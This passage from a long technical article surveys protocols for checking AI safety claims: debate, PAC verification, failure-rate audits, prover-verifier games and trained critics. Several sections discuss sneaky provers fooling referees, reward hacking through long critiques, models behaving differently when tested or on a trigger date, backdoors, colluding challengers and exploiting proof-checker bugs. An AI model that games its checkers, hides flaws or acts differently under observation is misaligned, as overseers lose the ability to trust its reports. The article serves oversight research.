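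Now suppose the prover says only 31 of the 60 studies support the claim. A single wrong answer can reverse the conclusion, so a random pick may have only a 1 in 31 chance of finding the lie, and ρ is 31. If the limit is 4, the challenger can reject this argument without looking at any of the studies. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since an argument that depends on every one of many human judgements deserves suspicion anyway.

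For other rules, the challenger gives each sub-claim a weight of at least 0. If changing the answers to some set of sub-claims would reverse the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the exact meaning of ρ. In the example, each of the 40 studies has a weight of 1/10, because any 10 of them could reverse the conclusion, so the total is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this number is also the smallest ρ for which an argument is ρ-stable.

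The challenger picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the prover's claim is false, correcting all the prover's wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1. The challenger therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. It doesn't have to know which answers are wrong, so obfuscation gives the prover no advantage.

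### What repetition costs

If the prover's first claim is false, a debate with d levels ends in a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1/64 for ρ = 4 and three levels. An honest prover who can always answer correctly and keep ρ low never loses, so the two sides can repeat the debate, and a single loss is enough to reject the claim. About 300 repetitions catch a false first claim with 99% probability. Each repetition needs at most one human verdict, while a full check of three levels, with each claim split into 60 sub-claims, would need 60³, or 216,000 verdicts.

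This guarantee covers every individual claim instead of an average. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, so each side can follow it without knowing what the other will do. For a single safety proof, both properties are large improvements on prover-estimator debate. The prover still has to find a way to split its claim with a low ρ, and one may not exist.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better for arguments of this kind. Suppose every step of an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ. To be right with 90% probability whatever the human verdicts are, a checker must examine about 0.8 × ρ^d verdicts. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 52. If it examines fewer, there is always some set of verdicts that would reverse the conclusion and that it is unlikely to examine. The result holds even if the challenger is honest and can see the whole tree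 of sub-claims, but it assumes that the final questions are all different.

The count includes questions that the challenger answers itself by predicting what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same tree with one human verdict because its challenger may examine all 216,000 final questions. This saves human time but doesn't bring the challenger's work close to ρ^d.

The lower bound also treats human judgement as an oracle, or *black box*. The sum-check protocol avoids such limits by using the formula behind the answers. Doing the same for human judgement seems implausible, since nobody can read the code that produces it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge could lead to better protocols.

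### Are the debaters and the referee good enough?

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities, at least one of which is truthful, and incentives that make them argue properly. The concern about equal ability is strongest for the original game, where a more capable liar could choose a line of argument that the honest side cannot follow. The later protocols are less demanding. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to do the reasoning itself but doesn't have to match the liar's ability. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the challenger only needs to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion.

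The need for an honest side is harder to remove. The usual approach is to reward each debater for winning, so that it will expose the other's lies even if honesty is not its goal. This works only if training succeeds in making the debaters try to win. If two copies of the same model are both trying to get overseers to accept a false safety claim, the challenger can concede.

A trusted program could solve this problem by replacing the challenger in Li and colleagues' protocol, since the challenger only calculates weights and makes random picks. Li and colleagues don't propose this. The program could easily find the weights for a majority vote, but for a complicated rule the calculation may become infeasible as the number of sub-claims grows. The debate would then involve only one AI, much like Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols. If a computation tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers,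 its ρ is at most about 1/ε. However, Chen and colleagues' protocols need a complete description of the computation at the start, while a debate can produce sub-claims as it goes along.

All the theorems also depend on a competent human oracle, because they define the truth as whatever the oracle would answer. If most engineers wrongly believe that dust can't affect a sensor, the honest debater loses on that question. Treating the oracle's answers as random allows for disagreement between people, but not for mistakes that most people share. In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. The 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem, along with debaters who hide information in their sub-claims.

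Even rare random mistakes matter when a single loss is decisive. If the referee misjudges 1% of final claims, an honest prover has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 300 debates. Overseers would therefore have to permit some losses, but a liar in the example may lose only about 2.5% of debates, including those lost through the referee's mistakes. Distinguishing that rate from the honest prover's 1% with 99% confidence takes well over 1,000 debates. Having several people judge each final claim would help if their mistakes are independent. A later section covers experiments on whether real debaters lead referees to the truth.

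### Why deductive proofs are the most sensitive arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate only the rest. The definition of sensitivity gives a good reason to divide safety proofs this way. Neither group of researchers has worked this out for safety proofs, so what follows is an inference from their results.

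A deductive argument with n steps fails if any one step fails, so every step needs a weight of 1, and ρ equals n. This is the highest ρ possible for an argument with n sub-claims, since giving each sub-claim a weight of 1 always satisfies the condition. Splitting the proof in stages doesn't help. If the prover repeatedly halves a proof with 2²⁰ steps, ρ is only 2 at each level, but these factors multiply over 20 levels to 2²⁰, or about a million.

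A long argument is not a problem if a machine can check every step. A proof checker can check a million steps, and a dispute game can handle much longer proofs. But an argument might instead rest on 1,000 human judgements, all of which have to be right. If only one is wrong, checking a judgement at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and a challenger who searches deliberately may have to examine nearly every judgement. If people also give the wrong verdict 0.1% of the time, a sound argument has only a 37% chance of passing a full check.

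A prover who wants people to accept a safety proof should therefore leave as few premises as possible to human judgement. If only 12 remain, the overseers don't need a clever protocol, because they can ask several people about each one. The prover can also support each premise with evidence that is still sufficient if parts of it are wrong, as in the example with 40 of 60 studies.

The premise that the environment model covers every relevant hazard is difficult to support in this way. If the prover lists 1,000 hazards and claims that the model handles all of them, ρ is 1,000. If the prover also claims that each hazard has three separate safeguards, any one of which would be enough, the claim is much less likely to be false. But a liar can still hide the failure in one hazard out of 1,000, so ρ remains 1,000.

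The list may also be incomplete. Checking hazards picked at random from the list will never reveal one that the prover left out, so the list's completeness has to be a separate claim. The best way to refute that claim is to name a missing hazard, which requires an inventive challenger rather than a program that picks at random.

A weaker claim about the listed hazards is much easier to check. If the prover claims only that the model mishandles fewer than 5% of the 1,000, at least 50 of its answers must be wrong for the claim to be false, and ρ falls to 20. Whether the weaker claim is good enough depends on what happens in the cases the model mishandles.

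## Checking claims about a model's failure rate

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model never gives harmful medical advice. Its developer can make the weaker claim that, on questions drawn from a stated distribution, the model fails at most a fraction ε of the time. A *distribution* specifies how likely each input is, as when a question is picked at random from those that patients sent last month. A referee can test such a claim without understanding the model.

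### Testing without a prover

Suppose the claimed limit is one failure in a million. If the true rate is higher, n random tests all pass with probability below 0.999999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about 3 million tests. A referee who sees 3 million tests without a failure can therefore rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. If a doctor has to judge each answer and takes a minute per answer, judging them all would take about 25 years of full-time work.

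A good model can still fail this check. If its true failure rate is one in ten million, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests. The referee could allow a few failures, but would then need more tests to reach the same confidence.

Failure rates well above zero take more tests to measure precisely than rates near zero. If no failures turn up, ruling out a rate above g takes a number of tests proportional to 1/g. Measuring a rate of around 10% to within g takes a number proportional to 1/g², because halving the random error requires four times as many tests.

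### PAC verification

A measured failure rate doesn't show whether a better model was possible. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) describes a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm this accuracy with random tests, but it could be excellent for a hard task or poor for an easy one.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced *PAC verification* for this problem (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The two sides agree on a class of models to compare with, and the prover proposes a model. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

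- Completeness: with an honest prover, the referee accepts a model whose error rate is at most ε above the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the referee accepts a worse model with probability at most δ.

If the class is known to contain a perfect model, the referee only has to test the proposed one. Otherwise, it needs evidence that every model in the class makes many errors. Suppose the models are alarms that go off when a sensor reading exceeds some cutoff. The prover claims that 15% of all readings are below 40 and dangerous, while another 15% are above 40 and harmless. An alarm with a cutoff of 40 or higher misses all the dangerous readings in the first group, and one with a lower cutoff goes off for all the harmless readings in the second. Every alarm of this kind therefore has an error rate of at least 15%, and the referee can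 check both percentages with a modest number of samples.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to models with d separate cutoffs. Learning such a model takes a number of samples proportional to d, but checking one takes roughly √d. The prover states how the errors are spread over all d parts, and the referee tests whether its own samples fit that description as a whole. As Shafer summarises the lower bound proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022), a referee with only random labelled samples always needs at least about √d/ε² of them, where d now measures how flexible the class of models is. For some classes, checking takes almost as many samples as learning.

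The prover can also supply correct answers, or *labels*, when these are hard to obtain. The referee sends it many inputs and checks some of the returned labels against ones it obtained independently. The prover doesn't know which labels the referee can check, so it would probably be caught if it falsified many of them. A few false labels could still go undetected, so the learning method has to tolerate some errors. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 10,000, ε = 1% and δ = 1%, the referee needs about 460 labels of its own, while learning without the prover's help would take about 100 million.

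Goldwasser and colleagues stress that a proof of correct training would not be a substitute for PAC verification, because a company can run the agreed algorithm perfectly and still get a bad model if its data is skewed or it is unlucky. But PAC verification shows only that a model is close to the best in its class, and even the best may fail too often to be safe.

### Letting the developer do most of the testing

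Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, check the failure rate itself using interactive proofs of proximity, which Chen and colleagues use for oracle answers. The developer is the prover and an outside auditor is the referee. With this kind of proof, the auditor has to examine only a small part of the data.

Suppose a developer claims that 10% of its medical chatbot's answers contain an error. The referee wants to accept if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of this, and to reject if it is more than 3 points away. Between these limits, either decision is acceptable. The difference between the limits is the gap g, here 2 points. The simplest version of the protocol works as follows:

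1. The referee draws 106,000 patients' questions at random and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the chatbot on all of them, has doctors judge the answers, and returns the 106,000 verdicts.
3. The referee rejects if the reported error rate is more than 2 points away from 10%.
4. Otherwise, the referee picks 920 of the questions at random, runs the chatbot on them and has its own doctors judge the answers. It rejects if any verdict differs from the developer's.

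If the true error rate is above 13%, the rate in a sample this large is almost certainly above 12.5%. The developer has to report at most 12% to pass the third step, so it must falsify at least 0.5% of the verdicts, or 530 of them. The probability that the 920 checks miss all of these is below 1%. The developer must send its verdicts before it learns which ones the referee will check.

The table compares the protocol with testing by the referee alone. The protocol's numbers use the constants in Couteau and colleagues' proof, and those for the referee alone use a standard approximation. In each case, the chance of a wrong decision is about 2% or less. For the smaller gap, the referee rejects if the true rate is more than 1.2 points away from the claim.

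| Answers judged | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| By the referee without help | 4,400 | 420,000 |
| By the referee with the developer's help | 920 | 9,200 |
| By the developer | 106,000 | 10.6 million |

The referee saves more work when the gap is small. The developer does about 25 times as much work as the referee would have done alone, although less cautious constants would reduce this. Couteau and colleagues think it reasonable for the developer to do this work, since it wants the certificate.

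They also prove that, for claimed rates well away from 0% and 100%, no protocol can improve on these costs by more than a constant factor:

- The referee has to judge about 1/g answers, because with far fewer it would probably miss the falsified ones.
- The referee and an honest developer together have to judge about 1/g² answers. If they could manage with far fewer, the referee could carry out both roles itself and measure the rate with less data than statistics allows.
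- The referee has to draw about 1/g² questions itself, however long the two sides talk. A dishonest developer can behave exactly as an honest one with a better chatbot would, so only the referee's own sample can reveal the difference.

The developer's help barely reduces the number of tests the referee needs to check a claim like "at most one failure in a million". If the developer reports no failures, the referee learns nothing new from its list of verdicts. The referee can expose a false report only by finding a failure itself, which still takes millions of tests.

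### When the judges disagree

Two teams of doctors won't give the same verdict on every answer, so a referee who rejects at the first disagreement would reject honest developers. But tolerating disagreements gives dishonest developers some room to cheat.

Couteau and colleagues show that the protocol can allow for disagreement between the teams if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. If the teams disagree on 2% of the answers, the gap has to exceed 4 percentage points. For yes-or-no verdicts, no protocol can work with a smaller gap, because the same verdicts from the referee's doctors would fit both a true claim and a false one. Checking a claim of zero failures to within one in a million would require teams that disagree on fewer than one answer in two million. Even then, the protocol would certify the failure rate according to the developer's doctors.

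In this version, the developer reports the number of errors in the whole sample and then in each half. The referee picks a half at random, the developer splits it again, and they continue until one answer is left for the referee's doctors to judge. They repeat this many times, and the referee rejects if there are too many mismatches.

### Generated test questions

A referee may find it hard to collect 106,000 real questions from patients. If a program can generate questions from random numbers, the two sides can agree on a short *seed* from which both derive the same list. The referee then only needs to generate the questions it checks.

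The seed can come from a public lottery held after the developer has fixed the model and the rules for judging. The developer then evaluates the list once, and any number of auditors can check the results. By Couteau and colleagues' formula, a list that covers 100 criteria is less than twice as long as a list that covers one. The auditors still have to keep their choice of checks secret until the developer has reported the results.

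The certificate then applies only to generated questions. If the generated and real distributions differ by at most τ in the probability they give to any event, the two failure rates also differ by at most τ. A τ of 1% may be acceptable when the claimed rate is 10%, but a claim of one failure in a million would need a τ of about a millionth. The possible error is larger for small groups. If 5% of the generated questions come from pregnant patients and τ is 1%, the failure rate for real pregnant patients could differ from the measured one by up to 50 points under the paper's bound. The protocol doesn't establish τ, so someone has to justify it separately.

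### Two competing provers

With one prover, the referee has to look for lies at random. A second prover can point them out, as in a dispute game, as long as at least one of the two is honest. *Refereed Learning* uses two provers this way to choose the better of two models that the referee can only query.

The paper's motivating example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a prediction can require making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope, so the referee wants to run as few experiments as possible.

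The main theorem covers models that take strings of d bits as input and give answers that are either right or wrong. For any positive ε and β, the referee has at least a 1 − β probability of choosing a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. The referee looks up only one correct answer, and its running time grows polynomially with d and 1/ε. If some errors are worse than others, a similar protocol guarantees a factor of 3 + ε instead of 1 + ε.

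The guarantee holds no matter how rare the errors are. Suppose model A is wrong on two inputs in a billion, model B is wrong on three, and they are never wrong together. Random testing would take billions of inputs to tell them apart. The protocol uses only the inputs on which the models disagree, since they score the same on all the others. These make up five inputs in a billion, and A is right on three fifths of them. About 130 random samples from this set would show with 99% confidence that A is better.

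The difficulty is drawing those samples, because the referee can't find the set by itself. The protocol solves this in four steps:

1. The referee picks a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.5. It asks the provers which input lies at that point if all the disagreements are lined up in a fixed order and spaced according to their probabilities.
2. To check the reply, the referee needs to know how much probability lies before that input. The provers settle this as in the debate about counting primes, with total probabilities in place of counts, and the referee checks only the last remaining input itself.
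3. The provers report the correct answers for all the sampled inputs. If they differ, the referee does the experiment for one input on which they differ, and from then on believes the prover who was right about it.
4. The referee chooses the model that is right more often on the samples.

With a single prover, the referee would have to look up the correct answer for almost every possible input to get the same guarantee. A weaker guarantee allows the chosen model's error rate to exceed the better model's by up to a fixed amount η. For this guarantee, a referee with one prover would need to look up about 1/η correct answers using the methods of Goldwasser and colleagues, while a referee with two provers would still need to look up only one.

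The strong guarantee requires that the referee can choose which correct answers to look up and knows the probability of each input. If the referee has only random samples, it needs at least 1/η of them, so it can't compare models whose errors are arbitrarily rare. Nobody can state the probability of every question a patient might ask, but a simulator may supply such probabilities.

The provers' work is also enormous, because they have to know where the models disagree. In general, they must try all 2ᵈ inputs, which is infeasible for 100-bit inputs. The paper proves that no general method is substantially faster if the provers can only query the models. Suppose each model answers "yes" on a single secret input, and one of the two is always correct. A prover can't tell which one until it finds one of the secret inputs. Even provers that can read the models' code would have to solve problems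 such as 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas that most experts believe takes exponential time. The provers can be fast in special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known bits of the input.

The counting game in the second step could also work on a single model, although the paper doesn't discuss this. One prover would state the total probability of all failing inputs, and the other would point out any false claim to the referee. The referee could then confirm a rate of one in a million by judging one or two outputs instead of 3 million. But the provers would first have to find every failure, and nobody can do that for a large model. The weaker guarantee is more practical because the provers only have to evaluate a random sample.

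### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

A failure rate measured on last month's questions may be wrong for next month's. During an epidemic, for example, patients may start asking about a disease that hardly appeared in the sample. Couteau and colleagues also point out that any change to the model, the question generator or the rule for judging answers requires a new certificate. Their guarantee doesn't cover a developer who can alter the model after seeing the test questions.

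Even if the distribution is right, a failure rate of one in a million can be too high. A model that answers 100 million questions a day would fail about 100 times a day at that rate. This may be tolerable if the model gets a date wrong, but not if it recommends a fatal dose. An average also gives every failure the same weight unless the scoring rule distinguishes them. Inputs that cause catastrophic failures can be so rare that no feasible sample contains one. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

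Attackers can choose their inputs instead of drawing them from the stated distribution. Someone who knows a backdoor can make the model fail every time, however rarely random inputs trigger it. Couteau and colleagues say that their protocol can certify how often a random small change to an input alters the answer, but not that every permitted change is harmless. An attacker without inside knowledge can keep trying random inputs. If a model fails on one random input in a million, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and a program can make them automatically.

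A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The theorems treat the model as a fixed function of its input, so they still hold if the model reacts to a feature of a question that suggests a test. But if that feature appears in the test questions and not in real ones, the two distributions differ, and the measured rate is weak evidence about real use. This is a strong reason to prefer real questions to generated ones, and to present them exactly as users would. The referee could also judge a random sample of the model's answers to actual users. The model then can't tell which answers will be judged, but any harmful answers in the sample have already reached someone. If the model can see the date, it could behave well until a particular day, and no sample drawn before that day would reveal the change.

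## Training models to act as prover and challenger

The guarantees of debate and the other interactive protocols assume that the players play well. In practice, the players are neural networks, which developers train by rewarding them for winning. Sometimes the referee is also a network, and has to learn to recognize a good proof while the prover learns to fool it. Whether the referee learns to accept true claims and reject false ones depends first on how the game is set up.

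### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *prover-verifier game*. A weak but trusted referee sees a problem and a message from a stronger prover, then answers "yes" or "no". The referee earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward only for getting a "yes", so the two cooperate when "yes" is correct and compete when it isn't.

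Suppose each problem is a claim that a particular robot arm is safe, and half of the claims are false. The prover can send a certificate, and only true claims have valid certificates. We want the referee to learn to check certificates and the prover to learn to supply them.

If the referee must commit to its strategy first, its best strategy is to check certificates. The prover then does best by sending a valid certificate for every true claim, and it can't get a false claim accepted. Anil and colleagues prove that with this order of moves, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems, provided such a system exists and the referee commits before seeing the particular problem. A referee that committed after seeing the problem could adopt "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever was correct, without learning to check anything.

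If the prover commits first, it does best by revealing nothing, because the referee can adapt to its messages and use any information in them to reject false claims. The prover's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the referee gives to "yes". If the prover always sends the same message, the referee stays at 50% and the average penalty is 0.69. If its messages let the referee give 99% to true claims and 1% to false ones, the average penalty rises to 2.31.

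If the prover and the referee commit to their strategies at the same time, the good outcome is an equilibrium. But there is also an equilibrium in which the prover sends noise and the referee ignores it, because neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

Prover-estimator debate needs the opposite order, with the prover committing before the estimator. But the estimator is a player that has to keep up with the prover, and the referee's rules are fixed from the start.

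Anil and colleagues tested the game on small images that contain a plus sign. The referee must decide whether the plus is blue, but it can look at only part of the image, so the prover tells it where to look. After training, the referee looked there and answered "yes" only if it found a blue plus. When the image had no blue plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find.

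The researchers then froze the referee and kept training the prover against it. The referee's "yes" answers were all still correct, and 99% were correct when the researchers optimised the messages directly. None of the "yes" answers from a referee trained with a prover that always argued for the correct answer were correct in these tests. Training with an honest prover therefore doesn't prepare a referee for a dishonest one. Even the better referee may accept some false proofs that these attacks didn't find.

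### Neural interactive proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that equilibria can fail to match proof systems if the game allows a wider range of strategies, such as choosing the prover's message at random. Their protocol, *nip*, lets the referee question the prover over several rounds. They compare it with other protocols, including a two-prover version called *mnip*.

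| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems it can cover in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | 1 | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | One message | MA (like NP, but the referee can use random numbers) |
| Debate | 2 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | 1 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | 2, unable to communicate | Several rounds | NEXP (certificates can be exponentially long) |

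"Neural Interactive Proofs" proves that a pair of strategies in nip is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the referee commits to its strategy first. This result requires the players' scores to depend on the worst possible input, while training normally improves the average over a sample. One remedy is to add a third network that searches for the inputs on which the referee does worst. The referee's training should also anticipate how the prover will respond to each change, which takes too much computation for large networks. The experiments use simpler training methods, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results.

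One task was to tell whether two graphs with about ten points each are the same apart from their labels. With nip, the referee learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. A referee can succeed by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other, which it can't do in a one-message game. Debate and mnip didn't improve the referee's accuracy, and Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task.

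The other task was closer to software verification. The referee, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language, with help from the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of fine-tuning, nip and mnip improved accuracy by around 11% over a referee trained alone. Of the methods tested, mnip left the fewest programs that the referee judged wrongly in all ten attempts.

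Some of this advantage may come from a weak baseline. The referee trained alone rejected too many programs, and the training made this worse by keeping only the games in which the referee had guessed correctly. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the correct answers during training, its accuracy rose considerably. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) said when presenting the work at the ICLR conference that there was "still much progress to be made on training algorithms".

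### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. One model solved grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller referee model, and the "sneaky" prover earned them for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The referee then learned from both kinds of solution before the next round.

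The researchers measured the referee's robustness by training new sneaky provers and counting the steps they needed to find a reliable way of fooling it. The number generally grew from round to round. When the referee was a hundredth of the prover's size (measured by training computation), no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A referee a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. A referee as large as the prover didn't become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

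People given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on. A model trained only to get the right answer became more accurate, but people found its solutions hard to check. The helpful prover was easier to check but less accurate, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's errors also seemed to become harder for people to spot, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

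The method needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which role a solution fits. An overseer checking whether an environment model covers every hazard has no such answers.

### Critics of proofs and critics of critics

A final answer can also be right when the reasoning is wrong, so it is a poor guide to a proof's quality. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to read proofs in ordinary mathematical language, list their problems and give a score of 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first, the critic's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if it invented the errors it listed.

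The researchers therefore trained a second critic to judge whether the listed errors were real and justified the score. Adding its verdict to the first critic's reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, without reducing the accuracy of the scores. But the second critic also measured that quality, so part of the increase may come from the first critic learning to write critiques that the second rates highly.

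The model that wrote the proofs had a similar weakness. When assessing its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the critic could easily find flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the self-assessment. A model that submitted a worthless proof and called it perfect earned 0. If it accurately described the flaws, it earned up to 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. The reward therefore gave the model a reason to admit its failures, but a much stronger one to write proofs that got past the critic.

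Mathematicians graded the final proofs, which gives better evidence than the model's own scores. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it wrote many proofs, criticised each one 64 times and used the criticism to improve them. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. These checks are weaker evidence than 64 independent reviews, because the same model wrote the proofs and the critiques and could miss the same mistake every time.

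In the last two rounds of training, the critics also labelled all the new proofs without human help. A proof counted as correct if repeated critiques turned up no confirmed problem. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a proof with a flaw that the critics consistently missed would enter the training data labelled as correct.

### Training with debate

Early debate experiments did not train the debaters. In 2022, short debates between people about a reading passage did not significantly help human judges, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Later experiments had better results, especially when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge.

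Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both sides of a debate about competition-style mathematics problems. As the prover, it writes a solution, and as the challenger, it argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model with fixed weights referees by voting eight times. The prover's reward is the fraction of votes it wins, and the challenger receives the rest. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

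Without a challenger, the prover soon learned to write wrong solutions that the referee accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as *reward hacking*. With a challenger, the referee's judgement stayed reliable for much longer and the prover kept its gains. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a challenger and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

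The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In preliminary runs without the limit, the challenger wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. The referee was biased towards long answers, and the challenger had learned to exploit this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to hack the referee unless developers restrict them. However, a challenger may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

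According to the same paper, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with easier problems. Their prover also became more accurate, but the challenger learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic helped, but optimising it added little. Elasky and colleagues found that debate between untrained models helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

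Whether the referee is a human or an AI model may also matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference and also tests whether panels of several referees do better than one. If the difference holds up, experiments with weak AI referees may underestimate how well debate works with human ones.

### Questioning frozen models

A protocol can also use models without further training. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had a prover answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model, usually a weaker one, could accept the argument, reject it or challenge the most doubtful claim, for up to 12 turns. The system treated an answer as reliable only if the second model accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

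On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers against Claude Haiku 4.5. The system treated 77% of the answers as reliable, and 84.2% of these were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, the system treated only 43% of the answers as reliable, but 97.6% of these were correct.

On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, this advantage disappeared for some weaker pairs of models, and accepted answers could be less accurate than rejected ones. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell when this has happened. A safety argument that is too hard for people to assess may well also be too hard for the weaker model.

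*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what would justify a stronger guarantee when a person does the checking. It requires knowing, for each check, a limit on how often a false claim could pass, whatever the prover answers, and how often the person makes a mistake. A language model's verdict has no such limit, but some checks do. For example, if a schedule violates at least one of its ten requirements, checking one at random exposes a violation with probability at least 1/10.

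As with repeated debates, each extra check adds another chance of rejecting a true claim, because the model may explain something badly or the person may misread an entry. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can still do better than one large check with the same total effort, if the small ones are sufficiently easier to get right.

### A trained prover and a fixed referee

Training can't weaken a referee that is a program someone has proved sound. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call a model *self-proving* if it answers a question and then convinces such a referee that the answer is correct.

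For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 answers 53 and adds the equation 212 − 159 = 53. The referee checks the equation and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Since every common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, none can be larger than 53. A model that answered 1 would need integers u and v with 212u + 159v = 1, but the left-hand side is always a multiple of 53, so no amount of training could get this answer accepted.

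The theory, published at NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), guarantees soundness for every question and every prover, with a small error probability s. Completeness, the rate at which the model succeeds in proving its answer, is only an average over some distribution of questions. If the model succeeds on a fraction β of them, at least a fraction β − s of its answers are correct. In the tests on greatest common divisors, the success rate reached 96%, according to Paper Notes' online summary, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. On the remaining questions, the user doesn't get an accepted proof but isn't misled.

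Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train the prover. In *transcript learning*, it imitates recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it makes its own attempts and learns from the accepted ones, so it must already succeed occasionally. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning produces a good prover under assumptions that simplify the training problem and may not hold for real networks.

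This arrangement suits formal safety proofs well. A model trained to write Lean proofs fits the definition if the proof checker is sound, and a failed attempt only wastes time. But a real proof checker may have bugs, and training against it rewards the model for exploiting them, as the pessimist in the 48-hour wager fears.

### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, describe what training would have to achieve before developers could rely on debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The argument rests on four premises:

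- Training has made the system good at the debate game.
- A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The system doesn't become much less honest after deployment.
- The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The first premise fails if the challenger is weak, because a flawed proof can then survive the debate and look sound. Suppose 10% of the safety arguments that overseers receive are flawed, and the challenger never defeats a sound one. If it exposes 90% of the flawed arguments, only 1.1% of the surviving arguments are flawed. If it exposes 20%, the figure is 8.2%, only slightly below the original 10%. Overseers therefore need to know how often the challenger finds flaws, which they can estimate by planting flaws and counting how many it exposes.

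A challenger may also find a flaw and not report it. In Kenton and colleagues' game, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the players can't both earn more by cooperating. A challenger could still concede if its goal of getting the claim accepted outweighs its goal of earning reward. Copies of a model can also miss the same flaws, so a false claim could be accepted without any agreement between them.

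Further training won't necessarily fix this. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model actually tries, so a model that never reveals a certain kind of flaw is never rewarded for revealing it, and it looks the same as a model that can't. Buhl and colleagues' argument therefore depends on guarantees that the model explores enough during training. Kenton and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because the rewards overcame prompts that told their model to behave badly. But a model that follows a bad instruction isn't necessarily trying to resist training, so this is weak evidence about one that is.

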